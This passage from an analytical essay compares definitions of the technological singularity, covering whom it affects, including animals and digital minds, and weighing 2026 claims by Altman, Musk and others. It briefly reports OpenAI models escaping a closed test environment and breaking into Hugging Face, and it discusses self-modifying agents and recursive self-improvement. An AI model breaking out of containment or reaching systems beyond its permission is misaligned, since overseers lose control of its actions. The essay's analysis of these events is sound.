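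Animals are bystanders under nearly every definition. They don't design machines, and apart from a few working dogs and horses, they contribute little to what our civilisation can do. This could change if people enhanced them, like the apes and dolphins that Veitas and Weinbaum imagine. Vinge proposed connecting the developing brains of animal embryos to simulated neural structures, which might eventually produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities". Such an animal could be a bearer, though presumably not a director, because nobody would have consulted it about the enhancement.

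Pearce thinks the effects on animals should be central. He predicts that the well-being of all sentience, meaning everything that can feel, will be the basis of civilisation after the singularity, and that biotechnology will remove suffering from the whole living world, including the wild. His reasons for expecting superintelligence to bring this about are roughly these:

1. Pain matters by its very nature. Someone whose hand is in a fire doesn't need a theory of ethics to know that it should come out.
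2. A mind that fully understood another creature's pain would represent it as vividly as its own.
3. A true superintelligence would fully understand every creature's experience, because ignorance of any part of the world is a failure of intelligence.
4. So it would act to end suffering wherever it could, much as we pull our own hands from the fire.

Some people with *mirror-touch synaesthesia*, who feel pain when they see someone else get hurt, come close to what step 2 describes. The obvious counterexample is a sociopath, who knows that his victims suffer and doesn't care. Pearce replies that the sociopath knows only that the pain exists, not what it is like. This may be true of sociopaths, but it doesn't rule out a mind that knows exactly what a pain is like and still doesn't care if others feel it.

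Step 3 has a different problem because it defines "superintelligence" to include caring. A machine that could outthink humanity in science, war and business but felt nothing would not qualify. Pearce accepts that such a machine might be possible, and that it could fill the world with bliss or misery without knowing the difference. His argument therefore gives no assurance about the machines people are most likely to build.

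Even if Pearce is right, what is good for animals could be bad for humans. He finds it unclear why a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes in our current guise" to walk the Earth. The animals in his scheme would also take no part in the singularity themselves. Other beings would rewrite the animals' genes to make them happier, not more capable, though the animals might still gain more from the singularity than anyone who took part in it.

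Other writers on animals and AI have concentrated on nearer-term effects. Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse, in *AI Ethics: The Case for Including Animals* (2022), discuss systems that manage animals on factory farms and self-driving cars that may run animals over. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. An intelligence explosion might end this by making cultured meat cheaper than chicken, or it might make factory farms so efficient that the number of animals killed doubles. Either outcome is compatible with every definition of the singularity.

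### Digital minds

The event can also affect machines, if they can have good or bad lives. A *moral patient* is a being whose interests matter for its own sake. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* distinguishes AI moral patients from digital minds, a term it uses for AI systems when there is enough evidence that they are moral patients to make some consideration worthwhile. A system could therefore be a digital mind, and deserve some caution, without being a moral patient.

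Under a machine-centred definition, the event affects a machine, which may or may not be a moral patient. Pearce believes that digital computers will never have experiences, because he thinks consciousness depends on physical processes in brains that computers can't reproduce. If he is right, an intelligence explosion in computers would affect machines for which nothing could go well or badly. Chalmers thinks a system with the right organisation would be conscious, whatever it is made of. He says that if researchers ran conscious AIs in a simulated world for safety, switching off the simulation would be a form of genocide, but they could slow it down instead.

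The event can also affect digital minds that take no part in it. If one system started an intelligence explosion while a billion older and simpler models were answering customers' emails, those models might well be deleted as a result.

Researchers have only recently begun to study AI welfare in detail. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a checklist of features that leading theories associate with consciousness. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that was. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be moral patients in the near future, and that companies should start to assess their models for signs of moral patienthood. In 2025, Anthropic let some Claude models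 end persistently abusive conversations as a precaution, while stressing that it didn't know whether the models had moral status.

Specialists disagree on whether digital minds will have good lives on balance, though they lean slightly towards thinking so. Developers might design digital minds for well-being, or they might neglect the question. Some specialists fear that intense suffering could occur during training, before anyone uses the finished model.

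Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider what would happen if digital minds did matter morally. They define a *super-beneficiary* as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and a *super-patient* as a being with a higher moral status than humans. They list nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. Some are practical, such as having low living costs or thinking thousands of times faster, which would fit thousands of years of experience into a calendar year. Others concern pleasure and pain. Evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them as much. Engineers could design digital minds without this imbalance.

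If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much digital life as human life. A government that shared out a basic income according to need would soon give almost all of it to digital minds. Digital minds could also reproduce by copying themselves, and would outvote everyone else in any election where each mind had a vote.

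*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this conflates two claims. A super-beneficiary is an individual that gains more from resources than any human could, but the ease of copying shows only that digital minds could be very numerous. If we simply add up well-being, a million ordinary minds and one enormous mind may have equally strong claims, but if the strongest individual claim comes first, numbers don't matter and a starving human might still outrank a million comfortable programs. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't apply to arguments based on faster thinking or greater pleasures, which would benefit each mind individually.

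Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of resources and humans keep 0.01 percent, rather than giving everything away. If advanced AI made the world a million times richer, the human share would be a hundred times the world's current wealth, so both sides would get most of what they want.

The bargain would be hard to keep once humans are a tiny minority. Developers could create digital minds that want to keep it, but many people would object to parents genetically engineering their children to be obedient, and it isn't obvious why creating an obedient digital mind would be better. The question may not be pressing for some time, since most specialists doubt that super-beneficiaries would account for much of digital welfare within the first ten years.

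### Extraterrestrial civilisations

If extraterrestrial civilisations exist, each could have its own singularity on the civilisation-centred definition. Its members would undergo it, and other civilisations, including ours, would be bystanders. Machine-centred definitions that use a human threshold are awkward to apply to other species. Von Neumann's remark concerns the human race, so an intelligence explosion in the Andromeda galaxy wouldn't count unless its effects reached us or we replaced "human affairs" with the affairs of whoever was involved.

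Physics limits the effects more strictly than any definition does. Nothing travels faster than light, so a singularity on Earth in 2030 couldn't affect a civilisation 1,000 light years away before 3030. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, a signal sent today would never reach beings in galaxies more than about 17 billion light years away. Pearce has this limit in mind when he suggests that a superintelligence would end suffering throughout its forward light-cone, the part of space and time that its actions can reach.

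We might already be bystanders to another civilisation's singularity without knowing it. Astronomers have seen no sign of one, which is some evidence that no nearby civilisation has undergone an explosion and spread across the stars. It is much weaker evidence against singularities in the civilisation-centred sense, because a civilisation could gain a capacity and never use it, and astronomers couldn't detect that.

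When Vinge tried to find where Good had proposed the Meta-Golden Rule, he found writings on "metalaw", a set of principles for dealing with beings from other worlds. Extraterrestrials might give a superintelligence a reason to follow the rule. If it expected to meet an older and stronger superintelligence, it might want a reputation for treating its inferiors well. This reason is weak, because the older mind would have to find out how the younger one had behaved and care about it.

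### Beings that owe their existence to the event

Many of the beings with the most at stake in a singularity would not exist without it, such as digital minds that developers create after an intelligence explosion. It is unclear whether the event affects these beings, because they have no earlier or alternative life for it to change.

The philosopher Derek Parfit analysed this puzzle in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he called it the *non-identity problem*. One of his examples is a policy of using up natural resources quickly. It gives people a higher standard of living for a couple of centuries and a much lower one afterwards. It also changes how people live, so different couples meet, and the same couples conceive at different times. After a few generations, nobody is alive who would have been born under a more careful policy. The problem then runs as follows:

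1. An act harms someone only if it makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. The people who suffer from the shortages would never have existed under the careful policy.
3. Their lives, though hard, are worth living, so the policy has not made them worse off.
4. So the policy harms none of them.

Most people think the policy is wrong all the same, and it is hard to explain why if it has no victims.

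Parfit asked how many people could truthfully claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. The singularity would also change who gets born, probably to a greater extent. Within a century or two of an intelligence explosion, perhaps every living human would owe their existence to it. In that case, if an event affects only people who would have existed without it but lived differently, the singularity would affect no human alive at that time. This would be true even if they were all slaves, provided that their lives were at least barely worth living.

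By the same test, the singularity might, oddly, not affect the bearer of superintelligence. If the singularity is the arrival of superintelligence, and engineers build the machine from scratch, the machine didn't exist beforehand, so the event would not affect it.

One response is to accept that only existing people matter. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version of this view, nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries, however wonderful their lives would be, and everyone has a duty not to create them if they would harm people alive today. Nicholas Agar has similarly argued that humans have a moral reason to oppose creating posthumans with stronger claims than ours. But most people reject the strict version because it also implies that we have no moral reason to protect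 future generations from climate change.

A more moderate, asymmetric view holds that there is a strong reason not to create miserable beings but no comparable reason to create happy ones. On this view, a company that trained a million suffering digital minds would have done something terrible to them, even though they would not otherwise have existed.

Parfit suggested that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anybody. If the same number of people will exist either way, it is worse if those who exist have worse lives than the others would have had. This principle explains what is wrong with using up the resources. It helps less with the singularity, which could change the number of beings by many orders of magnitude. Parfit never found a theory that satisfied him for cases where the number differs.

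For the narrower question of whom the singularity affects, it seems best to say that creating someone affects them if their life is good or bad for them. "Affecting" someone then doesn't have to mean making them better or worse off than before, and one can say that an event was bad for the slaves it created without knowing who would have existed instead. People who prefer the comparative meaning can keep it, but they need to list the created beings separately, or their account will leave out most of those who live with the consequences.

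### The groups under each definition

The table lists each group's role in a singularity that begins on Earth. The effect on bystanders, and on groups whose role is open, depends on what the event causes.

| The singularity is | Enhanced humans | Unenhanced humans | Animals | Digital minds | Extraterrestrials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arrival of AGI or superintelligence in a machine | Directors or bystanders | Directors or bystanders | Bystanders | The new machine is the bearer if it is a digital mind; others are bystanders | Bystanders, if effects reach them |
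| An intelligence explosion among machines | Directors or bystanders | Directors at the start, or bystanders | Bystanders | Bearers if they belong to the series, and perhaps directors | Bystanders, if effects reach them |
| Superhuman intelligence by any route | Bearers if they become superhuman | Directors or bystanders | Bystanders, unless someone makes them superhuman | Bearers if superhuman | Bystanders, if effects reach them |
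| The end of human affairs as we know them | Role open, but the event must change human life | Role open, but the event must change human life | Role open | Role open | Role open |
| A civilisation's capacity for sustained self-directed enhancement | Members, who share in bearing and directing | The same if they are members; otherwise bystanders | Bystanders, unless they become members | Members if they contribute and the civilisation has accepted them | Bystanders to ours, members of their own |

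## The definitions applied to imagined cases and to the claims of 2026

Five imagined cases show how much the AGI, superintelligence, intelligence explosion and civilisation-centred definitions differ. The verdicts use the stricter version of the civilisation-centred definition, which requires deliberate direction.

### Five imagined cases

| Case | AGI | Superintelligence | Intelligence explosion | Civilisation-centred |
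|---|---|---|---|---|
| A society enhances its members genetically for centuries and never builds AGI | No, because it has no such machine | Eventually, if its members come to far outperform today's humans | No, because each round takes a generation | Yes, once it can keep going and can choose to |
| AGI arrives and stays at the human level | Yes | Not for any one machine, but perhaps for many together | No, because intelligence never goes far beyond the human level | Depends on what the civilisation can do with the machines |
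| An explosion of machine intelligence kills its makers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for the makers, unless they already had the capacity; perhaps for the machines |
| A civilisation could enhance itself without limit and decides not to | No, unless it has already built AGI | No, unless it already has superintelligence | No, because nothing is growing | Yes |
| Rapid growth in machine intelligence stops at a ceiling | Yes, if the ceiling is at or above the human level | Yes, if the ceiling is far above the human level | Yes, if the ceiling is far above the human level and the growth was recursive | Yes, if only physics stops the growth and the civilisation directed it |

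The genetic society and the fatal explosion each meet only one of the two definitions, AGI or civilisation-centred. The same is true of the civilisation that holds back, unless it has already built AGI.

If each generation of the genetic society gained 6 IQ points, the average person after ten generations, or about 250 years, would be as clever as someone with an IQ of 160 today. That is extraordinary but not superhuman, since such people already exist. The society would need many more generations to produce a superintelligence, and nobody could use IQ scores to tell when it had done so, because the scores rank people against one another. Under the civilisation-centred definition, the singularity comes much earlier, when the society has a method that will keep working and a way to decide on its use. This could happen before the first enhanced child is born. A society that relied only on embryo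 selection would never qualify, because it would run out of useful variants.

AGI that stays at the human level is a hard case to judge, because a million such machines might together do what no human could. Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind discusses this in an essay that the Russian-language report *Что будет после AGI* (2026) summarises. He counts a system as superintelligent if it reliably outperforms large groups of specialists on tasks that take people years. He thinks that running AGI faster and in greater numbers might be enough to reach some forms of superintelligence, though coordination problems make agents less efficient as their numbers grow. Recursive self-improvement is one of his four paths from AGI to superintelligence, along with larger models, new designs and groups of cooperating agents.

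Human-level machines would also give a civilisation many more researchers. That might let it keep growing, but it might already have had enough human researchers to do so.

An intelligence explosion that kills its makers is a singularity under three of the four definitions. Under the fourth, the civilisation-centred definition, it isn't one for the makers, because they don't survive to carry out another round of enhancement. But if they already had safer methods and chose the fatal one by mistake, they had passed the singularity before they died.

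Makers can also die without their civilisation ending. The philosopher Susan Schneider, quoted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), warns that after too many changes to a brain, the person who remains may not be the original one. If she is right, the members of a society who all enhanced themselves radically with implants might unknowingly kill themselves. Their society could still pass the singularity, because its knowledge and institutions would carry on.

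Suppose, in the ceiling case, that machine capability doubles every month for ten months, which multiplies it about a thousandfold, and then stops growing for good because nobody can find another improvement. A society whose capability grows by 1 percent a year would need almost 700 years to gain as much. Yet the slow society may have passed the singularity on the civilisation-centred definition, while the fast one has not. Someone who wants a word for the more dramatic event will find this unacceptable. Also, five months into the rapid growth, nobody could tell whether it would eventually count as a singularity.

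### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis seem to mean

In May 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that he called the current progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal rather than the singularity itself. On 22 July, Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on X. Three days later, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

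Altman gave no definition in his podcast remark, but he had explained his view a year earlier. He wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". His reasons are mostly feedback loops. AI helps researchers build better AI, the money it earns pays for more data centres, and robots may soon help build more robots. He calls the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and says it isn't the same as an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy.

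The essay is not entirely consistent. An event horizon is a definite boundary, but Altman also writes that the singularity "happens bit by bit" along one smooth exponential curve, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve looks that way from every point on it, including 1990 on a graph of computing power, so no point is a natural place for the singularity to begin.

Altman also doesn't treat the future as unforeseeable. He expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, although he thinks the decade will be wildly different in other ways.

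He seems to mean a phase that has begun rather than a threshold that machines have crossed. The Indian Express reports that he told the podcast there had been no single tipping point. His singularity is closest to an intelligence explosion, except that people can still do much of the work and the machines needn't yet be far beyond the human level. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) read him as claiming that AI can now improve itself, which is more than his essay supports. Kahn's *Past the event horizon?* (2025) gave a more careful reading, in which researchers use AI to help develop more capable AI and the takeoff is fairly slow.

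Hassabis places the singularity in the future, but he and Altman could still agree on every fact, because nobody can say exactly when the lead-up ends and the singularity begins.

Musk didn't say what he meant in his July post, but his later one is clearer. On 22 November, after a mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk didn't name a model or give specific evidence in the post. He appears to use the superintelligence definition, or at least to think that superintelligence brings the singularity with it.

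Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in March that AGI had effectively arrived. If the singularity is defined as the arrival of AGI, his claim implies that the singularity had effectively arrived too. But The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he later dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up", so he evidently uses the word for something else.

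### The replies

Shivam reports what several experts told Business Insider about Altman's claim. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that he doesn't believe AI has reached the threshold, and that he thinks Altman doesn't believe it either. He pointed out that Altman had recently expected AI to be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Russell is using the intelligence explosion definition, which requires machines to do much of the work of improving machines. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that rapid progress "is not itself the singularity", which is consistent with defining the singularity as either an intelligence explosion or superintelligence.

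Bostrom also used the explosion definition. He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems can't keep learning as they work. He said using them is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". He also compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where nothing seems to change at the moment of crossing the event horizon. If that comparison is right, the normal feel of daily life is not evidence against Altman's claim.

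The economist Ajay Agrawal gave a different kind of reason, saying that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they display comes from the people who set their objectives. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a similar view from Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, who holds that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. Both men care about who directs the growth, so their standard is closest to John Smart's autonomy condition. Under the civilisation-centred definition, human direction would instead count in favour of saying that a human civilisation had passed the singularity.

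Only the author James Barrat agreed with Altman, citing the Hugging Face attack as evidence that AI had already "slipped from our control". His standard, loss of control, is not one of the four definitions, though it resembles the discontinuity Thorstad describes. The models did leave an environment meant to contain them, but Jackson points out that they were pursuing a task people had given them and that OpenAI could still shut them down. Even a complete escape wouldn't have shown that the models were improving themselves.

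The most developed reply came from Riemer and Peter (2026), two researchers at the University of Sydney. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, they describe Vinge's singularity as machines exceeding human intelligence and repeatedly improving themselves, and they argue that current AI does neither. Their definition is narrower than Vinge's, since he also allowed for humans becoming superhuman.

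Their argument against self-improvement runs as follows:

1. Training fixes a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds.
2. The model can't change its weights while running, so the model that attacked Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so.
3. AI does help to write code, generate training data and improve the software around a model, but people start and organise all of this.
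4. So today's AI can't make itself more intelligent.

The facts in the first two steps matter less than they seem to. A person's genes barely change during their life, yet the genetic society improves its genes from one generation to the next. AI could similarly improve through successors while each model stays fixed. The third step matters more because it concerns who directs the process.

Kahn describes an experiment that tests the boundary. In 2025, Jeff Clune and a team at the Japanese company Sakana AI published the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that examines logs of its own performance on a common coding test, makes one change to its own code and takes the test again. Over 80 generations, its score rose from 20 to 50 percent. The improvements still worked with a different language model, so they can't have depended on changes to one model's weights. The agent as a whole became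 better at writing code by changing itself, although Riemer and Peter could correctly say that it improved only the software around its language model, in a loop that people had set up.

Riemer and Peter also argue that there is no "single ladder" of intelligence. AI is already far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do, so asking which is more intelligent makes no sense. If so, machines can never surpass us, however good they become. In the University of Sydney's own version, *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), the headline says only that experts answer no, but the summary adds that AI can "not yet" make itself smarter. "Not yet" fits the argument about weights but not the one about ladders, which rules out machines ever surpassing us.

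A definition of superintelligence doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. It can require a machine to beat every human at nearly every task, with each task compared separately. Riemer and Peter are right that current AI doesn't meet this standard, but their argument doesn't show that no machine could.

### Which disagreements are about the word?

One way to tell whether a dispute is about facts or definitions is to ask whether the two people expect different things to happen. Russell uses Altman's own forecast as evidence against him, so they seem to disagree about how much research AI would have to do before "singularity" is the right word, rather than how much it will do by 2028. Agrawal and Altman may not disagree about the facts either, since Altman's essay also describes people using AI to build better AI.

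The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the chief executives making these claims had defined what they meant. This is a little unfair to Altman, who says a good deal in his essay about what he expects, but it is true of Musk's July post. Marcus's reasons for rejecting the claims, as The Week reports them, also draw on several definitions. He says there is no age of abundance, technological growth hasn't gone beyond human control, and firms that boasted of replacing workers with AI have quietly rehired people. Someone could accept all of this and still think an intelligence explosion had begun.

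Other disagreements are factual. Bostrom treats the lack of continual learning as an obstacle to self-improvement. Researchers could test this by checking whether agents with better memory make faster progress on long projects. People also disagree about dates. Marcus doubts that any single moment will deserve to be called the singularity, and says that if one does, it won't come this decade. In October, the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner said that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). These forecasts conflict if both men are referring to the same thing.

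Musk's exchange with the AI researcher Yann LeCun in November was partly about what AI can do and partly about what counts as superintelligence. LeCun replied that we supposedly have superintelligence but still don't have cars that can drive themselves in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in about 20 hours. One reader objected that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. That is a good point about how efficiently people learn, but the cars still lack the ability. Even if Musk and LeCun agreed about what AI can do, they could disagree about how many domains a superintelligence has to master. The usual definition requires nearly all of them, which favours LeCun, although someone who counts only intellectual work might leave out driving.

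### Verdicts on the evidence of late 2026

If the singularity is the arrival of AGI, it has probably not happened, though the answer is less certain than for the other definitions. Current systems do expert work in many fields, but if Bostrom is right that they can't keep learning on the job, they lack an ability that every well-educated adult has. They might already meet a looser standard that required only the ability to do most intellectual tasks when people give them the right notes.

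Superintelligence has not arrived, even though the evidence behind Musk's November claim is impressive. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step of an argument. The number theorist Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, independently written checker found no errors. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library also certified the proof of the original hypothesis.

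That leaves little doubt that the proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to understand it. Rubinstein's draft explanation of 22 November relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance before it awards its million-dollar prize for the problem.

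It is also unclear how much credit Claude deserves. By Alpöge's account, in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that involved some mathematics beyond his command. Even if Claude deserved all the credit, the proof would show superhuman ability in one field. Alexandr Wang of Meta was more cautious than Musk on the same day. He wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, said forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves.

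An intelligence explosion may have begun, but nobody has shown that it has. Models already do a good deal of AI research while people choose the tasks, and estimates of the feedback are too imprecise to show whether it is strong enough for an explosion. Shivam describes an experiment on an AI safety problem in which Anthropic's agents closed 97 percent of the available performance gap, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

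The pace of releases is a poor substitute for a measurement. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next leading model, then 73. Each gap was about 0.4 of the one before. If that had continued, all the gaps together would have added up to

$$444 \times (1 + 0.4 + 0.4^2 + \dots) = \frac{444}{1 - 0.4} = 740 \text{ days},$$

and Anthropic would have released infinitely many models by about March 2026. Instead, the gaps have averaged roughly 60 days this year. Companies also decide partly for marketing reasons what counts as a new version.

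An intelligence explosion must also, by definition, carry intelligence far beyond the human level. If progress stopped next month, we would have seen only some fast growth that resembled the start of one. Altman's statement, though in the present tense, is therefore partly a forecast, and no evidence available in 2026 could fully confirm it.

Under the civilisation-centred definition, whether the singularity has happened depends on how strictly one reads "self-directed". On a loose reading, humanity passed it long ago, so Altman is right that we are past it, but this is not a recent development. Kurzweil's recent remarks fit this reading. He told Fortune that building thinking machines is "a way of us expanding who we are", and that expanding how we think defines humans.

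On the strict reading, humanity as a whole must also be able to choose its enhancement, and in 2026 it probably can't. In July, more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI and chip companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development in case they are needed. The researchers probably would not have asked if such ways already existed. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", even if the laboratories agree in principle that someone should stop.

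Marcus disagrees, saying that we can "perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to" and that greed is the main reason we don't. If he is right, humanity has more control over its own enhancement than Gao thinks. It is also closer to the civilisation-centred singularity than Marcus would want to say, since he denies that any singularity is near.
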